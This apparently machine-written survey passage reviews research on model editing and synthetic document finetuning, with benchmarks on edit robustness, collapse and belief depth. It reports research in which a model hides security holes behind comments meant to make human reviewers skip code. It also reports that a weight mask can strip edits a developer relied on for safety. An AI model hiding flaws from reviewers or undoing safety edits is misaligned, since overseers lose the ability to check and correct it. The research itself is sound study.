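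Later edits seem to erase earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and dropped sharply as more batches followed, and success on later batches started lower. MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits at once, but with 1,000 edits neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama 3 at any batch size.

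These experiments left out AlphaEdit and other editors designed for long sequences. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, tested three of them on 1,000 zsRE facts with Llama 3 8B:

| Editor | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing, exact match | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
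| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The newer editors have therefore largely fixed the collapse, at least for 1,000 facts on this dataset. But teacher forcing still adds 18 to 31 points to their scores. With teacher forcing, even the unedited model scores 45.7% on a set of answers, although it can write only 18.1% of them exactly.

### Negated questions

An edit can make a model produce the right words without making it take account of the sentence they complete. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. One of their examples is an edit about the French actress Danielle Darrieux:

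- **Edit:** "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" should now continue with "English" instead of "French".
- **Negated question:** "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" should not continue with "English".

They also did the reverse, editing the model with the statement that her mother language is *not* English and then testing it with the ordinary prompt. A model that had learned this fact should not answer "English".

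The researchers tested nine locate-and-edit methods on two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 for each dataset. They counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the target word ("English" in this example). These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
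| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

On three of the four datasets, the model usually gave the target word whether or not the question contained "not". The other eight editing methods had similar results.

Liu and colleagues suspect that editors exploit shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks find a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The editor searches for the smallest change that produces "English", and the search has no check for when "English" would be wrong. This may happen because these methods read the key vector, described earlier, at "Darrieux", before the model has processed "is" or "is not", so both edits use the same key. The search for the value vector then raises the probability of "English" in both cases.

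The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. After editing with each of the nine methods, Llama 3 gave the target word for only 4% to 8% of negated questions on Wiki-CounterFact. The main results also lack an unedited model for comparison, and language models often handle negation badly even without editing. An unedited model would be right to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", so the same answer from an edited model could come from its old belief. The reversed procedure gives better evidence, because the old belief can't explain why a model would answer "English" after an edit that denies it.

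This result would be a serious problem if it carried over to values, because many moral rules are prohibitions. A developer who edited a model with "Reading a colleague's private letters is not acceptable" might make it more likely to write that reading them is acceptable. Using "forbidden" instead of "not acceptable" would avoid this error, but the model might then also write "forbidden" after "is not".

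In a second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a complete statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the corresponding statement true only 37.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on the true-or-false test. The edited models may have been relying on the old fact when they rejected the statements. But the right answer was always "true", so without results for the unedited model, a general tendency to answer "false" could explain part of the low scores.

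### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that offer the model's old answer and the new one. In one version the model must pick one of them, and in another it can also answer that it is uncertain. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer without teacher forcing but doesn't choose it from the options.

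Without any extra text in the prompt, the unedited Llama 3 8B chose the new answer for 33.7% of the facts. This rose to 79.4% after AlphaEdit, but only to 41.9% after RLEdit and 37.3% after UltraEdit. (The paper's text describes RLEdit and UltraEdit as falling below the unedited model, which these figures don't support, but the change is small either way.)

Gu and colleagues show the rate of surface compliance only in a plot, but their other scores give a lower bound. With RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 72.5% of the facts and chose it for 41.9%. If both scores cover the same facts, surface compliance occurred for at least 30.6% of them, or about four in ten of those for which the model wrote the new answer. For UltraEdit, the lower bound is 21.2% of all facts. AlphaEdit's two scores are almost equal, so they neither show nor rule out surface compliance.

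A large shift in probability did not guarantee the right choice. The researchers computed

log P(new answer) − log P(old answer)

for the edited question. After RLEdit, this margin averaged 8.17, which means that the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. Yet when both answers were in front of the model, it still chose the old one more often than not.

Surface compliance is good evidence that an edit is narrow, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model may use different weights for the same fact in open and multiple-choice questions, so an edit could change the weights for one format and miss those for the other. Either way, someone who wants to change a belief is left with an edit that doesn't carry over from one format to the other.

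The researchers also edited the same facts three times. They first inserted the correct answer, then a false one, and then the correct one again. These are the shares of questions for which the model chose the answer inserted in that round:

| Editor | First edit | Second edit | Third edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

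Changing the answer back to the first one never fully restored the score. This is a disadvantage for alignment because developers would probably want to revise a statement about values several times as they discover its consequences.

### Doubt and reminders

People argue with chatbots and mention related facts, so an edited model has to give the new answer in more than a single question. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They made single CounterFact edits to a 7-billion-weight Llama model and then changed the text around the question. In some tests they added a Wikipedia passage about the subject, with the old answer removed. In others they also replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun, or expressed doubt about the new fact.

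| Test | ROME: new answer | ROME: old answer | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| With a passage about the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| With a passage and a pronoun | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| With doubt | 16.9% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

The same happened in conversation. The researchers had GPT-4 play a user who approached an edited fact through related topics, without revealing the new answer. In 38% of 50 such conversations, a Llama 2 model with a MEMIT edit gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, and the model's answers became confused after the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist.

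Cao and colleagues reused two of the doubt prompts. The first objects that the new answer can't be right and asks the model to rethink. The second states the old fact, adds an apology as if the model had already conceded, and asks again. On Llama 2 7B, ROME edits survived the first prompt in 3% of cases and the second in 41%. On GPT-2 XL, they survived the first in 36% and the second in 7%. The exact wording apparently matters at least as much as the strength of the objection. The second prompt also partly tests whether the model stays consistent with the preceding text, because that text already includes a concession written in the model's voice.

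In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) reminded models of the old answer instead. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They placed one of three texts before the prompt whose answer had been edited: a short Wikipedia summary about Biden, his name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer without such a text but returns to the old one with it.

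With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old CounterFact answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME and 52.8% after MEMIT. With the question, it did so in 34% to 39% of cases with each of the three editors. AlphaEdit therefore shares many of the older editors' failures. These percentages don't show how common such failures are among edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which ROME, MEMIT or MEND edits had already failed in this way.

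The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into token probabilities as if it were the model's final vector. They found two effects:

1. In early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject's name. The old answer did not become stronger there.
2. In later layers, particular attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) added the old answer to the vector from which the model predicts its next word.

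Switching off these heads after ROME edits to Llama 3 lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore cause part of the reversal, but far from all of it.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge, but the heads could be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt, since all three added texts are about the old answer. Repeating a third name instead and checking whether the model outputs it would help test this. Ma and colleagues' results are better evidence of recall because they had removed the old answer from the passages, although other details could still point to it.

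A prompt can also override a model's ordinary knowledge. Gu and colleagues added passages supporting either the old or the new answer to their multiple-choice questions. A passage supporting the old answer cut the rate at which the model edited by AlphaEdit chose the new answer from 79.4% to 5.9%. But a passage supporting the new answer raised the rate at which the *unedited* model chose it from 33.7% to 88.5%. So an edited fact that a contradicting document can override may still be much like the model's other knowledge. To show that an edit is unusually weak, researchers need to test facts from pretraining in the same way, as in the experiments on synthetic documents discussed later. Irrelevant passages are a better test because they give no reason to change the answer, and the model edited by AlphaEdit did fairly well with them, choosing the new answer 69.4% of the time.

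Edits made with some newer methods do hold up when the model is prompted to doubt them. In tests by Cao and colleagues on Llama 2, edits made with MEGA survived the two doubt prompts in 100% and 97% of cases, and edits made with SAKE, an earlier method that also steers activations, survived in 92% and 96%. This is weaker evidence of belief than it appears, because both methods apply their change whenever a detector recognizes a question about the edited fact, so the model can keep giving the same answer whatever anyone argues. With MEGA, Llama 2 correctly answered only 7% of the questions about facts that follow from the new answer, and 25% of those that described the subject without naming it.

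It is also unclear how much an edited value should resist challenges. If a colleague tells the office assistant that a promised report can wait, the assistant should perhaps accept this, since people can release others from their promises. But it shouldn't stop treating promises as important just because someone writes "No, it can't be".

### The old fact inside the model

The most direct evidence that old facts survive editing comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a single change to the weights could undo many unrelated edits. If ROME and MEMIT had overwritten each old fact, removing weights should not bring those facts back.

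Their tool is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two grids number by number keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the others to zero. For each combination of editor and model, the researchers trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits. The training had three aims:

- make the old answer more probable than the new one
- remove as few weights as possible
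- keep the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model

They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that it had not been trained on for ROME, and to 1,000 for MEMIT. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. Afterwards, they usually did:

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more probable than new | Same top answer as before editing |
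|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The last column shows that, in most cases, the model's top answer under the mask was again the one it had given before editing. This is stronger evidence than the old answer becoming more probable than the new one, which a mask could cause just by damaging the edit. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, but masking one of them was enough to bring back the old answer.

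Holmov and colleagues propose that these edits work by outweighing the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had pushed towards the original answer before editing. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while later feed-forward steps behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the extra attention. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' earlier finding that attention in the middle-to-late layers provides most of the push towards a new answer.

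In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while ROME was making its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME depends heavily on the masked weights. A different editor, or ROME at a different layer, might still work without them. They did not test AlphaEdit or editors that use a trained network, so it is unknown whether one mask could undo those edits too.

### What recovering the old fact proves

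If a mask restores an old answer that wasn't used to train the mask, the edited model must still contain that information, because the same mask is used for every fact and can't contain the answers. A reminder that names the old answer is much weaker evidence, since the model can copy the answer from it.

But a model can retain the old fact without still believing it. Someone who learns that a museum has moved from Paris to Rome still remembers the Paris address, which would be a problem only if they kept using it for travel plans. The true-or-false and multiple-choice tests are therefore more relevant to belief than the mask, because they show which answer the edited model uses without the mask altering its weights. AlphaEdit did well on those tests in one study and badly in the other, but the studies used different models and datasets.

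The mask does show that an edit is easy to undo. Anyone who has the weights and knows which layer was edited could train a mask on their own edits and then use it to reverse someone else's, without knowing what those edits changed. That would help a defender remove planted misinformation. If the result for facts also holds for values, it would also let others remove an edit that a developer relied on to keep a model safe after releasing its weights. An ordinary user can't apply a mask, but may be able to bring back the old answer just by objecting to the new one.

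Edits may also be easy to detect. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers distinguished edited facts from unedited ones by their internal representations, and suggest that the shared mechanism leaves a recognizable trace. This counts against the idea that an edited fact is stored like any other, but the edited facts could differ partly in strength. GPT-2 XL assigned its original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and the new answers 87% after ROME edits. A classifier might be detecting that unusually high probability, and an edit that raised it less might be harder to detect.

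## What edits do to the rest of the model

An edit can successfully change its target fact and still damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or writing a coherent sentence. Specificity scores can miss this damage because they cover only a small sample of other facts, so several groups have tested the general abilities of edited models. Some models performed as before, and others could output only random characters. All the edits in this section concern facts.

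### Single edits that break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to apply single edits from CounterFact, each to a fresh copy of the original model. They screened every edited model by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. At that level, a model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 1,000 equally likely tokens.

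A single edit caused collapse in 77 cases with GPT-2 XL, 85 with GPT-J and 21 with Llama 2 7B, a tiny share of the dataset. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, from 75.4% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing.

The edits that caused collapse looked harmless. One replaced the creator of Minecraft with IBM. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of these edits was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. In Llama 2, it was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Edits that caused collapse in Llama 2 also changed the weights far more than edits that did not.

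Specificity scores did not reveal the damage to the model. After an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, GPT-2 XL had perfect specificity but a perplexity of 6,275. After an edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, its specificity was zero, though its perplexity did not change from before the edit.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure, so a developer could check it after each edit and discard the harmful ones. This would help a lot with ROME. When Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits to Llama 2 in a row, its perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5. When they used the 107 edits that had caused collapse in at least one model, nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits.

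### From dozens of edits to hundreds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested longer sequences. Their exams included MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. These are the scores of Llama 2 7B after CounterFact edits made one at a time:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
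| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | – | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | – | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

Guessing would give 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer picks an option. One of the other exam questions asks for a program's total downloads over three months. The right answer is 366. After 50 ROME edits, the model still wrote fluent sentences but concluded "3 * 3 = 9. The answer is 9." After 100, it kept repeating "4. 4. 4." After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

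Li and colleagues concluded that most editors preserve general ability for a few dozen edits at most. PMET and MEND preserved it for longer in the tests shown in the table, but not in other settings. PMET reduced Mistral 7B's score to zero within 20 edits. Yang and colleagues found that 107 ordinary MEND edits ruined the same Llama 2 model that still worked after 1,000 in the table. So the number of edits a model can take depends on the model and the set-up as well as the editor.

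In the same study, dozens of edits to ordinary facts lowered models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognizes hateful text. These scores are a crude measure of safety, though, because many of them rose again after 100 edits, when the models were badly damaged.

### What newer editors improved

AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that preserved keys hardly use, can make many more edits than MEMIT before the model's general abilities collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The model's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT but didn't collapse until about 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

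Their own method, REVIVE, can be added to existing editors. It breaks the original weight matrix into separate input-output directions, ranks these by strength, and removes any part of an edit that would change the strongest ones. Editors combined with REVIVE kept 86% of the model's GLUE performance on average after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also greatly slowed the growth of the edited weights. In one layer of GPT-J, MEMIT raised the overall size of the weights from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to 163 with it.

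Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this growth in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They start from an odd result on Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, but editing 10,000 facts jointly still worked. They then prove upper limits on weight growth after t edits. The limit rises in proportion to t for MEMIT, rises with log t for AlphaEdit's way of protecting earlier edits, and stays constant for joint editing.

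The difference comes from what each new edit adds. Liu and colleagues derive a one-at-a-time update that gives exactly the joint solution, and it can be rearranged as

change to W = λ(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

- k is the key for the new fact.
- r is the change in output that the fact would need in the original, unedited model.
- Δ is the sum of all earlier weight changes, so Δk is what earlier edits already add to the output for this key.
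- A is a running total that records the old keys and those of every edit so far, and λ sets the weight given to new facts.

Errors from earlier edits don't accumulate because the update subtracts Δk. The proof assumes that the method edits one layer or treats each layer independently.

With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5% after 10,000. Between those two points, efficacy fell from 98.8% to 91.3% and generalization from 54.4% to 49.0%. Specificity was low at both points, 11.3% and then 8.8%, but this is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score, because even an unedited model may rarely rank the expected word first. Still, the MMLU scores show that a long sequence of weight edits need not destroy a model's general abilities.

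### The collapse hypothesis

Why would a small change in one layer affect abilities that have nothing to do with the fact? *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes the Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis. (Another version of the paper calls it the dimensional collapse hypothesis.) The argument runs as follows:

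1. A layer's output vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. This unevenness is the "collapse", and it exists before any editing.
2. An edit shifts these vectors slightly, and part of the shift falls in each direction.
3. A shift of a given size is a much larger disturbance in a direction where the vectors normally hardly vary.
4. If many edits push the same way, the disturbance grows in proportion to their number.
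5. Later layers depend on how the vectors lie relative to each other, so the disturbance spreads and eventually harms reasoning.

The paper measures the disturbance in direction k as

Rₖ = |cₖ| / (typical size of the vectors in direction k)

where cₖ is the part of the shift that falls in that direction. Suppose the vectors typically have size 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit shifts both by 0.1. Then R is 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second. After 100 edits that all push the same way, R is 1 in the first direction and 1,000 in the second.

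In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors do vary unevenly, about 40 million times as much in the strongest direction as in the weakest. But "collapse" is a strong word for the layers that editors usually change, since by the paper's own measure, over 3,000 of the 4,096 directions are still effectively in use there. The share drops to a quarter only in the last layer.

The link from R to lost ability is weaker. During sequential editing, higher R went with lower efficacy for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). R and the damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

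An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They added random noise of equal size to different groups of directions in Llama 3's weights. Noise in the strongest directions sharply reduced GLUE scores, while noise in the weakest had little effect. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because one studies directions in the weights and the other studies directions in the activations. Still, later layers may hardly use a direction that carries almost no signal, in which case even a thousandfold disturbance would do no harm. The ICML paper doesn't claim that the weak directions are important, and it presents the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis. For now, uncontrolled growth of the weights seems a better-supported explanation, because two groups found methods that limit the growth and both methods preserved general ability.

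### Leaving the weights alone

The practical half of *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* compares weight-editing methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores new facts as text. For each question, SCR searches the stored text and adds any relevant fact to the prompt. If it finds none, the model answers as usual.

The models had to write their answers unaided, and another language model judged them. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on all four criteria as the number of zsRE edits grew. AlphaEdit reached 69.5% efficacy and 55.5% generalization after the full set, but only 8.4% specificity and 8.6% downstream consistency. The researchers also edited a version of Llama trained to reason step by step before answering. These are its scores after sequential editing:

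| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Downstream consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

Specificity here seems to mean accuracy on unrelated questions, since the unedited model scored 15.5%. AlphaEdit roughly halved that score. But on mathematics, AlphaEdit barely reduced accuracy after 100 edits, while ROME reduced it to almost zero. In some cases, an edited model would have given the new answer immediately, but it returned to the old one as it reasoned, or made up an explanation to connect the two.

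*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results a year earlier. It shares four authors, its main models, its editing datasets and SCR with the later paper, so it looks like an earlier version of the same evaluation and adds no independent support.

SCR has an advantage because its store contains the facts that the test covers and its weights can't deteriorate. It also makes each answer slower. It scored 45.3% on downstream consistency, far ahead of the editing methods, but still missed more than half of the consequences. Like the other external memories, SCR doesn't change the model's own beliefs, so it is mainly a point of comparison here.

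### Weighing evidence after a thousand edits

General exams can miss damage too. Many deployed models look up documents before they answer, and when a document contradicts what is stored in a model's weights, the model has to rely on one or the other. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests whether editing some facts changes how a model handles these conflicts about other facts.

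The test used 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct knew well and that had no subject in common with the edits. For each one, Anand wrote passages supporting a different answer and computed

A = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

given the question and the passage. A is positive if the model sides with the passage and negative if it sides with its memory. A model that discriminates well should have very different values of A for different facts. It might have −20 for a passage that puts Paris in Germany, and +2 for one that corrects the birthplace of an obscure painter. The average of A can hide a change, because some facts move up while others move down, so Anand measured the spread (the standard deviation) of A across the facts.

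After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA, the model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, but the spread of A on false passages fell by 36%. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the spread fell by 38% and MMLU fell only slightly, to 60.5%.

A smaller spread would be harmless if the model remained most confident where it was most often right. Anand ranked the decisions by the absolute value of A and calculated the error rate as the model answered a growing share of the questions, starting with the most confident. The average of these error rates rose by 0.107 with the cautious LoRA and by 0.102 with MEMIT, compared with 0.005 for random weight changes of the same size. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

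Anand argues that this is separate from a general loss of ability. LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but tripled the model's perplexity, from 9.8 to 29.0, which weakens its result as evidence for that claim. Random noise that raised perplexity to 26.0 increased the average error by 0.088, not much less than LoRA did, although it also cut MMLU to 37.3%. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because perplexity rose only to 11.5.

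The effect also appeared with a real search system. For each question, the system retrieved one correct document, one outdated document and one written to mislead. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. The test is deliberately hard, since ordinary searches rarely return so much conflicting information. In Mistral 7B, the LoRA effect was in the same direction, but its size varied more than threefold depending on the order of the edits.

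Three of the five combinations of model and editor that Anand ran fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and specificity looked normal. Anand used published settings for AlphaEdit and MEMIT, but estimated their statistics on old keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made both editors somewhat less stable.

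### Inserting many statements about values

Suppose a developer wants to insert 200 statements about topics such as promises, privacy and honesty, and each needs ten edits to cover its exceptions. That makes 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 after about that many edits made one at a time, and 1,000 edits ruined Qwen2.5. None of these studies inserted values, so the limit for values could be higher or lower.

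Inserting all the statements at once would be safer, but developers will want to revise them, and those revisions would again be sequential edits. The update by Liu and colleagues could handle additions. Reversals are harder because the method solves for all edits jointly, so it would try to fit both the old statement and its replacement to nearly the same key. The model would end up somewhere between the two unless the developer also subtracted the old statement from the running totals.

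A developer would also have to test much more than the inserted statements, since a ruined model can still repeat all of them. Perplexity and a general exam would reveal a collapse, but they might not reveal that the model has become worse at judging evidence, which it needs to do well to act on a value. For example, the office assistant might get a forged email saying that the colleague no longer needs the noon report. If it believes the email, it will break its promise even if it gives promises exactly the intended weight.

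## Training on synthetic documents and the depth of the resulting belief

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a model learns a new fact from generated documents, much as it learned the old one in pretraining, so researchers don't have to find where the model stores the fact. SDF uses far more compute than an edit with ROME or AlphaEdit, but the resulting beliefs survive reasoning and argument much better if the fact is plausible. Nearly all the experiments in this section insert facts, and two also examine the model's behavior.

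### From a claim to a set of documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure. One of their test claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual advice is 350°F. The steps are:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, the right way to bake is at 450°F and with frozen butter.
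2. Summarize the description as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
4. Have the language model turn each type into specific ideas for documents.
5. Have it write several documents for each idea.
6. Have it criticize and revise each document, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
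7. Train the target model on the finished documents by next-token prediction, as if they were more pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues first thought that the revision step helped a lot, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the language model that wrote the first drafts had not received the description, and some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

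Models trained only on documents about cakes tend to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. To counter this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short marker in front of every synthetic document. The training doesn't reward the model for predicting the marker. The model thus learns to start writing about the inserted fact mainly when it sees the marker, but it still absorbs what the documents claim. A full set for one fact has 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, and cost between $16 and $80 to generate in 2025.

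The long description can also specify consequences that a bare edit request leaves open, such as whether the length of a year on Earth would change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The documents can then include these details.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents and tested it with questions of increasing difficulty. In the hardest test, the model read a description of the real world and one of a world where the inserted fact was true, and had to decide which was more likely to be accurate. The model rejected less plausible facts more often in this test. After training on documents about a cubic law of gravity, for example, it used that law to solve a physics problem but recognized it as false when it saw both descriptions.

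In another experiment, a model acted on a claim that it rejected on reflection. Wang and colleagues trained the model on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security holes in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added these comments to its code, although it almost never chose the claim as true in the comparison test. The same thing happened when the researchers put the claim in the prompt instead, so SDF wasn't necessary for the effect. The result is still a reason to test how a model acts separately from what it judges true on reflection, even for simple facts.

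Developers already use SDF to teach models more than facts. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. This report covers experiments with such documents after those that edit moral judgements directly.

### Three methods and twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how far an inserted fact behaves like one that the model learned in pretraining. They look at three properties:

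- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answers or someone argues against them.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The facts fall into four grades of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends:

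| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution (they voted to keep them) |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, Syria's government crushed an uprising against Assad (the uprising succeeded) |

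Results for events after the model's training cutoff need careful interpretation, because training doesn't have to overwrite an existing belief. Before training on the synthetic documents, the model often rated the false versions as more likely, since the researchers had picked real events that were surprising. One of the five "false" facts in the paper's list, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event.

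The study compared three ways of inserting each fact. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and edited all of them into the model. For SDF, they trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

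### Using the fact

In the cake example, each test of generality is less direct than the one before. In the first, the model does a task where the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. In the second, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several guesses, of a quantity such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

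Another language model then judged whether each response matched the false world or the real one. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but prompting and SDF both led the models to use the inserted facts in all three tests, though much less reliably for egregious facts in the practical tasks.

In one test, the models made a Fermi estimate of the yearly tuition American universities in the Northeast earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The inserted fact was an invented discovery that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The SDF model's answer included demand created by this discovery and came to $66 million. The prompted model's answer also mentioned the discovery but came to $23 million, about the same as the answer from the model edited with AlphaEdit, which didn't mention it.

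The scores for these tests are harder to interpret than they look, because the judge's instructions differed between tests. In the Fermi test, the researchers excluded responses that mentioned neither 350°F nor 450°F as ambiguous. A high score therefore means that the model usually gave the false details when it gave any, but it could have ignored the fact in many other estimates. In the test of consequences, the judge normally counted a response that didn't mention the false fact as agreeing with the real world. That rule lowers SDF's score, so its success there is better evidence that the model used the fact without a reminder.

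The SDF documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

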